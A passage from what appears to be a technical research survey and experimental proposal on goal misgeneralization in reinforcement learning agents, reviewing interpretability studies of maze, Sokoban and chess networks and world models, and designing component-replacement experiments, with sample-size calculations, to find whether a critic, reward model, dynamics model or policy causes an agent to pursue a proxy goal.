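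The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 over all target squares with one channel altered and 0.695 with all eleven.

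These figures are per step, not success rates. If each step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 3% of the time, though it could still reach the target by a longer route. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer to.

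Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The "top-right vector" comes from comparing a maze with a version whose top-right corner is easier to reach, and adding it made the agent more likely to go to that corner. Applying both together produced both effects. This supports the conclusion that the policy has at least two goals, whose influence depends on the maze, and that different activations contribute to each.

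Reversing the vectors did not reverse their effects, however. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make the corner less attractive. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. The subtraction may therefore erase information about where the cheese is, without changing how strongly the network responds to cheese it has detected.

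This network's encoder still represented the cheese, which defined the intended goal. The network used the cheese's location but often went to the corner anyway, so the fault lay in how later layers combined the two goals. The training set-up may explain why the network kept both. Heading for the corner was enough for most of each route, but the agent had to find the cheese within the 5 by 5 block to finish. The networks trained with 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 blocks didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region. An agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always in the same place had even less need to represent the coin, so the maze result doesn't show that such an agent represents it.

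The maze experiments measured only effects on actions. The actor and critic share most of this network, so the critic may use the same channels, but Mini and colleagues didn't report how the critic's output changed.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The maze network reacts to one image at a time, but other agents trained without an explicit world model appear to plan. The best-studied ones play Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their network, called DRC, is trained with an actor-critic method. It has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

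Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

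To test whether these routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the difference for boxes was smaller, with 56.2% for trained probes and 31.5% for untrained ones.

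In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested their own DRC agent on standard difficult levels, a harder test than specially built ones. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false predictions and is 100 for a perfect probe. It also gives the share of interventions after which the agent acted as intended. In the best-case column, an intervention counts as successful if any alternative that avoids an obvious dead end works.

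| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Interventions using the probes for the next box and the player's direction had little effect on the agent, although the next-box probe was slightly more accurate than the player-direction probe. Only interventions using the box-direction probe had a strong effect. That probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, which is good evidence that the network holds a plan and acts on it.

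Interventions on the player's direction worked in almost all of Bush and colleagues' levels but in only 7.1% of Taufeeque and colleagues' cases. The difference may come partly from the experiments' designs. Bush and colleagues' levels always had a workable alternative, whereas most alternatives in a difficult level are bad. Bush and colleagues also altered several squares at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square and left the rest of the plan in place. They found that the network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening. The player's movements may also follow from the plan for the boxes, in which case changing only the movements would have little lasting effect.

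Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later examined how the network builds its plans. They found channels that store the direction in which a box will be pushed from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, and the network uses them to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values mark obstacles. The connections amount to part of a dynamics model, which the network learned without a training objective for it.

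Evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it replaces an unworkable route with a longer one, or assigns a box to a different target. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The network may instead improve a single plan using rules of thumb.

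Neither of these studies tested goal misgeneralization. Bush and colleagues show examples of plans in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced the network's output layers with probes so that it could play on larger boards. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. These results measure only competence under distribution shift, because the boxes still belonged on the targets and no proxy goal diverged from the intended one.

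### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, without its external tree search. This version of the network learned by supervised training on the results of an earlier version's searches, so it is not a typical reinforcement learning agent. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller one did not.

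In these puzzles, a probe could predict the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized network. The researchers then replaced the trained network's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this on the square where that later move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

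Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Removing it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses the later move in choosing the first. They cover one line of play in puzzles selected for their difficulty, don't test a distribution shift, and don't show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

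Look-ahead inside a network may not determine the move it chooses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether the look-ahead fails there or works normally and is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override it. The chess network mixes the priors and look-ahead in the same layers, whereas MuZero has a separate policy prior and search that researchers can swap out.

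### A faulty policy may contain other faults

The Sokoban and chess results show that a policy can contain a model of what actions do, and perhaps some way of judging the outcomes, so it can be more complex than the single rule "always go right" used in the table of corridor agents. Suppose component replacement shows that a PPO agent's policy is enough to produce the run to the wall. That would narrow the search for the fault but would not explain the failure. The policy might contain only the simple rule, it might plan a route to the wall as its target, or it might plan a route to the coin that a habit of moving right then overrides. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

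*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also describes an algorithm that recovers an approximate model from the agent's policy. The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many goals, so it doesn't establish whether an agent trained only to finish CoinRun levels contains a model.

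### The internal states of world models

Similar work on agents with explicit world models is scarce. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the reward model and critic of a Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC agent respond to the object that defines the intended goal after that object has moved. No study seems to have even probed a TD-MPC agent for such an object. Research on other world models and other objects gives partial answers.

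World models often encode the objects that matter in a game. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly in both models. The probes explained 81% to 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position and less than 60% of the variance in its vertical position. Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes found, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This is weak evidence that the model uses those directions, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, which might have had a similar effect. Zhang didn't study a distribution shift, a reward model or a critic.

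Information that the encoder stores about an object may be lost during imagination. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 on images of a coloured shape in front of random video backgrounds. They probed its internal state just after it received an image and again after 15 imagined steps, about as far as DreamerV3 imagines in training. After the imagined steps, information about the kind of shape had collapsed. The encoder had stored the shape's position almost exactly, even though the position was random at every step and so did not help prediction.

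The paper attributes this to DreamerV3's image-reconstruction training, which gives most weight to whatever covers the most pixels. A coin covers few pixels, so this training may do less than hoped to preserve it. If the coin vanished from imagined states, the reward model and critic couldn't respond to it, however well they had learned. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no reward, and therefore no reward model, critic or behaviour to test.

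*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the coin problem because one of its tasks is CoinRun. The researchers had a world model predict four steps, then replaced part of its internal state for one step with the corresponding part computed from the real image. The model then predicted eight more steps without further replacements, and the researchers scored how well the predicted images matched the real terrain.

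For DreamerV3 in CoinRun, the replacement improved the score by 1.06 percentage points immediately and by an average of 1.20 over the next eight steps. For STORM, a transformer-based world model, the gains were 6.17 and 3.35 points. In DreamerV3, the lasting benefit passed through the recurrent memory. The replacement changed only the other part of the state, so the small gain doesn't mean that DreamerV3 makes little use of terrain information. Methods that had to infer the correction without the real image did worse, with a lasting gain of at most 0.38 points for DreamerV3 in CoinRun.

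Yao and colleagues showed that researchers can correct an imagined state and trace how long the correction lasts. But they measured terrain rather than the coin, and they tested predictions rather than an agent's choices. Although their test levels were new, the experiment did not separate the coin from the wall.

Anand and colleagues' decoder showed a player's character disappearing from MuZero's imagined states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) studies a small agent on Mountain Car, mapping the critic's output over the agent's internal states and plotting real trajectories beside imagined ones. The map shows which states the critic rates highly, but identifying the feature responsible would take an intervention that changes one feature at a time.

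In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added image reconstruction to MuZero's training to inspect its imagined states in two board games and three Atari games. The states were better in the board games. They also found that MuZero's planning can correct for inaccuracies in its dynamics model. Detecting a misplaced coin in an imagined state with a probe therefore doesn't show that the error caused a wrong move, because the search may have chosen the same move without it.

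## An experiment to tell critic, reward model, dynamics and policy failures apart

Probes show what information a network holds, and component replacement shows how much a part affects behaviour. Tracing a wrong goal to its source requires using both on an agent that has learned one. The experiment proposed below would do this by combining methods that researchers have so far used separately.

Experimenters train agents with a coin in a fixed place and test them with the coin elsewhere. They check that the agents are still competent and measure what each part (critic, reward model, dynamics model or policy) has learned. Then they replace the parts with corrected versions, one at a time and in combination, to see which replacements make the agent go to the coin.

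### Training and the check of competence

A maze is a better starting point than CoinRun because a short program can compute the distance from every square to the coin, and therefore the best achievable return. CoinRun has jumps and moving enemies, so its best returns would have to be estimated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid worlds would also work, because the reward in one of them is usually in a corner.

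The laboratory would train PPO, DreamerV3, MuZero and TD-MPC2 in a maze with the coin always in the upper right corner. TD-MPC2 outputs continuous actions, so it needs a version in which it pushes a ball along the passages. PPO and DreamerV3 can learn both versions, which would help compare results between them.

Each type of agent also needs a control group that has the same network and amount of training, but is trained with the coin in random places. If the control agents find the coin in the test levels, that type of agent can learn the intended goal. If they don't, we can't use the experiment to draw conclusions about that type's goals. Wan and colleagues similarly don't judge an agent that fails to learn its first task.

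In the test levels, the coin and the corner should lie on different branches of the maze. In each episode, the agent then reaches the coin, reaches the corner without the coin, or reaches neither. The counts of all three outcomes should come from the same test levels, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment. An agent that mostly reaches neither has a capability failure, and the laboratory should exclude it. A run with an invisible coin shows how often an agent reaches the coin's square by accident.

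The agent should also fail only some of the time, because if it never reaches the moved coin, a repair that helps only a little may have no visible effect. Langosco and colleagues placed the maze's reward at random within a region around the corner and found that agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Changing the region's size would therefore let the laboratory adjust how often the agents fail.

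A maze agent that always heads for the corner gives its dynamics model narrow training data. *AnyGoal* describes a world model with similarly narrow data, trained on recordings of an agent pushing a T-shaped block. It did poorly on a task that required avoiding the block, although that takes only familiar movements. To guard against this, the laboratory could add episodes of random movement to half of the training runs and keep the coin in the corner throughout. The dynamics model would then learn what every move does, while the reward would still not distinguish the coin from the corner.

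### Readings that leave the agent unchanged

Researchers would test the encoder first, because every other part depends on its output. They would train a probe on that output to predict the coin's position in levels with randomly placed coins, then test it on other such levels, with the usual control probes. If the probe fails, the encoder has probably discarded the coin's position.

The experiment would test the reward model by varying the coin independently of the wall, or of the corner in the maze. In the four test scenes, the agent would step onto a coin beside the wall, step onto a coin elsewhere, reach a wall with no coin, and step onto an empty square. Only the first and last scenes occurred during training, so quite different reward functions could have fitted the data.

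| What the reward model has learned | Coin at wall | Coin elsewhere | Wall, no coin | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward for the coin | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| reward for the wall | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| reward only for both together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average, weighted 70 to 30 towards the coin | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Researchers should take these readings on both real and imagined states. DreamerV3 predicts reward from a state, so they can encode the image of the final step. MuZero and TD-MPC predict the reward for an action, so researchers encode the image from one step earlier and supply the last action. For imagined states, they encode an image from several steps earlier and use the dynamics model to generate the states in between. If the outputs follow the coin on real states but the wall on imagined ones, the failure is probably in the dynamics model.

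To check this, researchers can use two kinds of probe to track the coin through the imagined steps. A probe trained on encoded images shows whether the coin stays in place, drifts to the corner or fades. But imagined states may store the same information in a different form, so a low score from this probe doesn't prove that the coin is gone. A separate probe trained on each imagined step would show whether the information survives in any form. But it could also hide a fault by learning to undo a regular shift in position that the reward model and critic would not correct.

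The critic's estimate for a state needs to be compared with both the return that the agent's current policy actually earns from that state and the best achievable return. In the corridor with the coin at cell 2, the two returns differ sharply for an agent that runs right and has a critic based on distance to the wall.

| Agent's position | Critic's output | Return of the current policy | Best achievable return |
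|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3, beside the coin | 5.31 | 0 | 10 |
| cell 9, beside the wall | 10 | 0 | 5.31 |

This critic is wrong by either standard. A critic that output 0 in both cells would be accurate about the current policy but would not guide a planner to the coin. The test for a faulty critic is therefore whether its output matches the current policy's return. In MuZero, the relevant policy includes the search. TD-MPC's critic learns the value of its policy prior, so researchers would also have to run the prior without the planner.

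Splitting the critic by reward component can give a more detailed diagnosis. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trains a separate value function for each component and uses their outputs to find prediction errors and missing input features. The coin is the only reward in these tasks, so the critic can't be split this way, but the method would suit a follow-up with several rewards.

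None of these readings shows why the agent acts as it does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) analyses a method that divides a critic's output among the features of a state, and finds that the results explain the critic's predictions but have no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. To show that a faulty part causes the agent to run to the corner, researchers have to change that part and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

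### Replacing parts of agents that plan

For MuZero and TD-MPC, the laboratory can replace parts after training. Five changes cover the main hypotheses:

- **Exact dynamics.** The simulator carries out each imagined action and draws the resulting image, and the agent's own encoder turns the image into an internal state. The learned reward model and critic stay in use. In MuZero, researchers would apply the dynamics function to each encoded state, keep its reward output and discard the predicted next state.
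- **True reward.** The simulator follows the same imagined actions and supplies the real rewards. The learned dynamics model still supplies the states for the critic.
- **Corrected values.** The best achievable return replaces the critic's output. In CoinRun, the critic of a control agent could supply an estimate, provided it reads the simulator's image through its own encoder.
- **Uniform policy prior.** MuZero's search gives every action the same prior probability. TD-MPC's planner leaves out the sequences that its policy proposes.
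- **Longer horizon.** The planner looks further ahead, in levels with the coin at different distances. If only the critic is wrong, success should rise steeply once the horizon reaches the coin.

Unlike Hamrick and colleagues' simulator test, this design repairs dynamics and reward separately. Re-encoding the simulator's images also preserves the encoder's faults. The true rewards and corrected values, however, bypass the encoder because the simulator computes them from the coin's real position.

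The first four changes can each be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Every trained agent should play the same levels under all 16. He and colleagues used a smaller design of this type when they crossed models and policy priors in MuZero, but it did not include a critic or a proxy goal.

In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied another kind of agent, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They divided its output into four parts: the reasoning, the decision to search or answer, the search query and the final answer. They had either the trained model or the model from before reinforcement learning write each part, and tested all 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions from each of two datasets.

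They also checked their software by running each model alone, once in the original program and once in the program that can switch between models. The accuracies agreed to within about one percentage point in 28 of 32 comparisons and differed by at most 2.3 points in the other four. A world-model experiment needs the same check, since a bug in the code that swaps parts could look like a faulty part.

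The next table gives the predictions for the corridor. The coin is at cell 2 and the agent starts at cell 4. The planner looks one step ahead, or two in the last column. It tries every action, except in the policy prior row, where it tries only the actions that the prior favours.

| Fault | No repair | Exact dynamics | True reward | Corrected values | True reward and corrected values | Uniform prior | Horizon of 2 |
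|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic values the wall | wall | wall | wall | coin | coin | wall | coin |
| Reward model rewards the wall | hovers | hovers | coin | hovers | coin | hovers | hovers |
| Critic and reward model both favour the wall | wall | wall | wall | hovers | coin | wall | wall |
| Dynamics model moves the coin to the wall | wall | coin | wall | hovers | coin | wall | wall |
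| Encoder omits the coin | wall | wall | wall | hovers | coin | wall | wall |
| Policy prior rules out going left | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall | coin | wall |

"Hovers" means the agent moves back and forth near the coin without taking it. Running to the wall and hovering both count as failures, so a success count would not show a change from one to the other. The laboratory should therefore record where the agent goes under every combination.

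Most of the faults produce different rows, but an omitted coin produces the same row as a critic and reward model that both favour the wall. The probe can separate these two cases, although behaviour can't. If the encoder's output contains the coin's position, the critic and reward model received that information but didn't use it; otherwise, they never received it. A dynamics model that misplaces the coin also requires both true reward and corrected values if the dynamics are unchanged, but exact dynamics alone fix the fault.

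A real agent will rarely match one row exactly. Its reward model may respond partly to the coin, or its dynamics model may misplace the coin only on some paths. The table is therefore most useful for ruling out hypotheses. For example, if using exact dynamics doesn't change the agent's behavior in a large set of levels, a misplaced coin can't be the only fault.

### Retraining agents that do not plan

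Dreamer's critic and reward model do not affect a trained agent's actions, so the laboratory has to retrain the actor to test them. It would freeze the encoder, dynamics model and reward model, then reinitialize the actor and train it on imagined trajectories. It also has to reinitialize the critic, because the old critic could lead the new actor to pursue the old goal.

Even a perfect world model can't distinguish the two goals if every imagined sequence starts with the coin in the corner. The laboratory should therefore also record images of moved-coin levels, without their rewards, and use them as starting states in some retraining runs. The frozen reward model then has to supply the rewards in situations where the coin is not in the corner.

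If the new actor goes to the coin in fresh test levels, the world model held enough information, and the fault lay in the old actor or in the situations it learned from. If it goes to the corner, the laboratory repeats the retraining with true rewards from a simulator that follows the same imagined actions. Reaching the coin this time would point to a fault in the reward model. Continued failure would suggest a fault in the dynamics model or the encoder, since an actor can't steer towards a coin that is missing from its input, whatever rewards it receives. A planner, by contrast, can reach the coin with true rewards and corrected values even if its encoder has dropped the coin.

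The retraining method could also cause failure, as with the Dreamer agent that reliably regained a forgotten skill only through imitation. The survey *World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a world model's value can't be judged independently of the policy learning built on it. The laboratory should therefore try both reinforcement learning and imitation, after first confirming that both work in the frozen world model of a control agent trained with coins in random places.

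PPO has no world model to freeze, so the laboratory could instead replace its critic with corrected values from the start of training and give the actor its own image network. If the actor still learns to run to the corner, the failure requires neither a faulty critic nor shared features. This result is likely because values based on the coin and values based on the corner are identical in the training levels.

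Results from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, also suggest that a good critic may not be enough. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) examines how performance changes with the amount of data under different training choices. It finds that the main limits are often how the method derives a policy from the value function and how well that policy generalizes at test time, although value learning is commonly thought to be the bottleneck. The paper is a precedent for tracing poor performance to one stage of learning, but poor performance in its experiments doesn't imply that the agent learned the wrong goal.

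### An invented case with two faults

The following figures are invented. Suppose a trained MuZero agent plays levels where the coin lies beyond its usual search depth, and the laboratory measures how often the agent reaches the coin.

| | Learned values | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward** | 10% | 20% |
| **True reward** | 15% | 80% |

True reward alone adds 5 percentage points, and corrected values alone add 10. Both together add 70. The part of the gain that appears only when both repairs are in place is the interaction:

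$$80-15-20+10=55\text{ points}.$$

The corridor agent whose critic and reward model both favour the wall shows how this can happen. If only the reward model is replaced with the true reward, the agent never gets close enough to the coin for its plans to include that reward. If only the critic is corrected, the agent approaches the coin but still predicts no reward for taking it.

Repairing both the reward model and the critic raises success by 70 points, to 80%. The gains from repairing each one alone add up to only 15 points, so a researcher who tested only single repairs would conclude that both parts matter little. In the fully repaired agent, restoring the learned reward model lowers success from 80% to 20%, a loss of 60 points, and restoring the learned critic lowers it to 15%, a loss of 65. These losses add up to 125 points, which would suggest that both parts matter a lot.

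Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, offer a compromise. They average a part's contribution over every possible order of repairs. True reward adds 5 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 32.5. Corrected values add 10 points if they come first and 65 if they come second, so their share is 37.5. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which here is 70 points.

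Repairing the critic gains 10 points if the reward model stays as it is and 65 if the reward model has already been repaired, so the critic's share of 37.5 points isn't the gain in either case. Which part is to blame depends on what the laboratory wants to know. If it can repair only one part, the critic is the slightly better choice. Either fault alone is enough to keep the agent from the coin most of the time. The four percentages can't show where the faults arose, because an encoder that omits the coin could produce the same pattern.

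Chandradevan and colleagues found a real example of such an interaction. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of an agent based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, by 31.6 points on one dataset. When the trained model took over only the reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.1 points, and when it took over only the decision to search or answer, accuracy fell by 2.5. When it took over both, accuracy rose by 6.4 points. By their Shapley values, reasoning contributed 10.3 points and the decision 5.8, but much of that contribution appeared only in combination with other roles. They therefore recommend reading the Shapley values together with the interactions.

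Interactions aren't always strong. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captions images in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into possible captions, and a third component ranks the captions. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output, then measured how many of 1,000 images received a satisfactory caption.

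| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| none | 57.8% |
| visual detector | 68.0% |
| language model | 59.3% |
| ranking | 73.6% |
| all three | 86.9% |

Correcting the three components one at a time adds 27.5 points in total, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all of them together, so on average their contributions are nearly separate. Errors in individual captions were harder to attribute to one component. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses one of the system's captions, which wrongly placed a blender on top of a cake, and finds a problem in every component. The laboratory should therefore also check whether the average hides differences between levels, such as between those with near coins and those with distant ones.

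### What can spoil a replacement

Repairing one part of an agent can make the agent worse if other parts have adapted to the fault. In one example from Nushi and colleagues, the visual detector wrongly listed a computer in an image. Correcting the list produced a worse caption, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and generated a sentence about a person instead. Similarly, a critic that has learned to compensate for errors in the dynamics model could give less accurate values once the dynamics are exact.

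Replacement parts may also be incompatible with the agent's internal states. Chandradevan and colleagues could switch models in the middle of a task because both models read and wrote ordinary text. But the parts of a world model exchange lists of numbers whose meaning differs from one training run to the next. A critic from a control agent can't use another agent's internal states, so it needs its own encoder and the simulator's image. Even the agent's own critic may respond differently to freshly encoded states if it learned mostly from imagined ones. Dreamer's states also include a recurrent memory, which researchers would have to update along the simulated path.

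Each replacement can first be checked in new levels where the coin is still in the corner. The agent normally succeeds there, so exact dynamics, true rewards and corrected values should leave its success rate about the same or improve it. If success falls, the replacement doesn't work with the rest of the agent, and its effect in the moved-coin levels has no clear interpretation. With every part exact and a uniform prior, the planner should also reach nearly all coins. If it doesn't, its search is too small to test the other hypotheses.

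Replacing the critic after training does not undo its earlier influence on the shared encoder and the policy prior. A repair at test time can therefore show where a fault now affects behaviour, but not always where it began. Training some agents with separate encoders would show how much sharing the encoder matters.

The policy prior can also make good repairs look useless if it keeps MuZero's search from ever trying the first step towards the coin. A uniform prior removes this obstacle, but it can make search with the learned model fail, as it did in He and colleagues' tests. The laboratory should therefore test the uniform prior with both exact and learned dynamics. It could also give the search a control agent's prior, which favours useful moves but not the corner.

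Retraining a reward model on moved-coin levels alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, as in the tests with changed rewards. The new levels also give the agent information it didn't have before. If the agent then finds the coin, the improved training data may be the reason, so the result doesn't prove that the original reward model caused the failure. The experiment could separate the effect of the new information from that of the extra training by keeping the other parts frozen and retraining a second group on the same number of additional levels with the coin in the corner.

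### How many training runs the experiment needs

Agents trained with the same settings but different random seeds can learn different goals. A thousand test episodes measure one agent's behaviour precisely but show almost nothing about what the next training run would produce, so the unit of replication is the training run.

Suppose the laboratory classes each run as having learned the coin or not, and wants to distinguish a group in which 50% of runs learn it from one in which 70% do. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

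$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 93$$

independent runs, where p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.6. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one V100 graphics processor for each PPO run, so two groups of 93 would take about 5,600 hours. The cost for the other three agents would be different.

Using each run's success rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict can reduce this number. How much depends on how similar the episodes of one run are. If the correlation between two episodes of the same run is ρ, then m episodes carry as much information as

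$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 episodes and a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed value), a run counts as only about 5 independent episodes. Reaching 93 would then take 19 runs per group. Playing 10,000 episodes per run would hardly help, because the total per run can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. A pilot study with a few runs of each agent would give a first estimate of the correlation.

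Replacing a component at test time takes fewer runs than comparing separately trained groups, because each agent serves as its own control. If substituting the true reward raises success by 20 points on average, and the gain varies between agents with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 10 runs give the same chance of detection. Interactions are harder to measure because they combine four success rates instead of two. If the errors in those rates are independent and equally large, an interaction needs about twice as many runs as a single effect of the same size.

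Most of Hamrick and colleagues' results come from ten runs per setting. Twenty runs of each agent, with twenty controls, would be a reasonable start for finding large effects, such as the 55-point interaction in the invented case. They would be too few to detect small differences between Dreamer and MuZero, or to test all 16 combinations for significance without many false positives. The laboratory should therefore choose its main comparisons in advance and confirm any others that look promising with new training runs.
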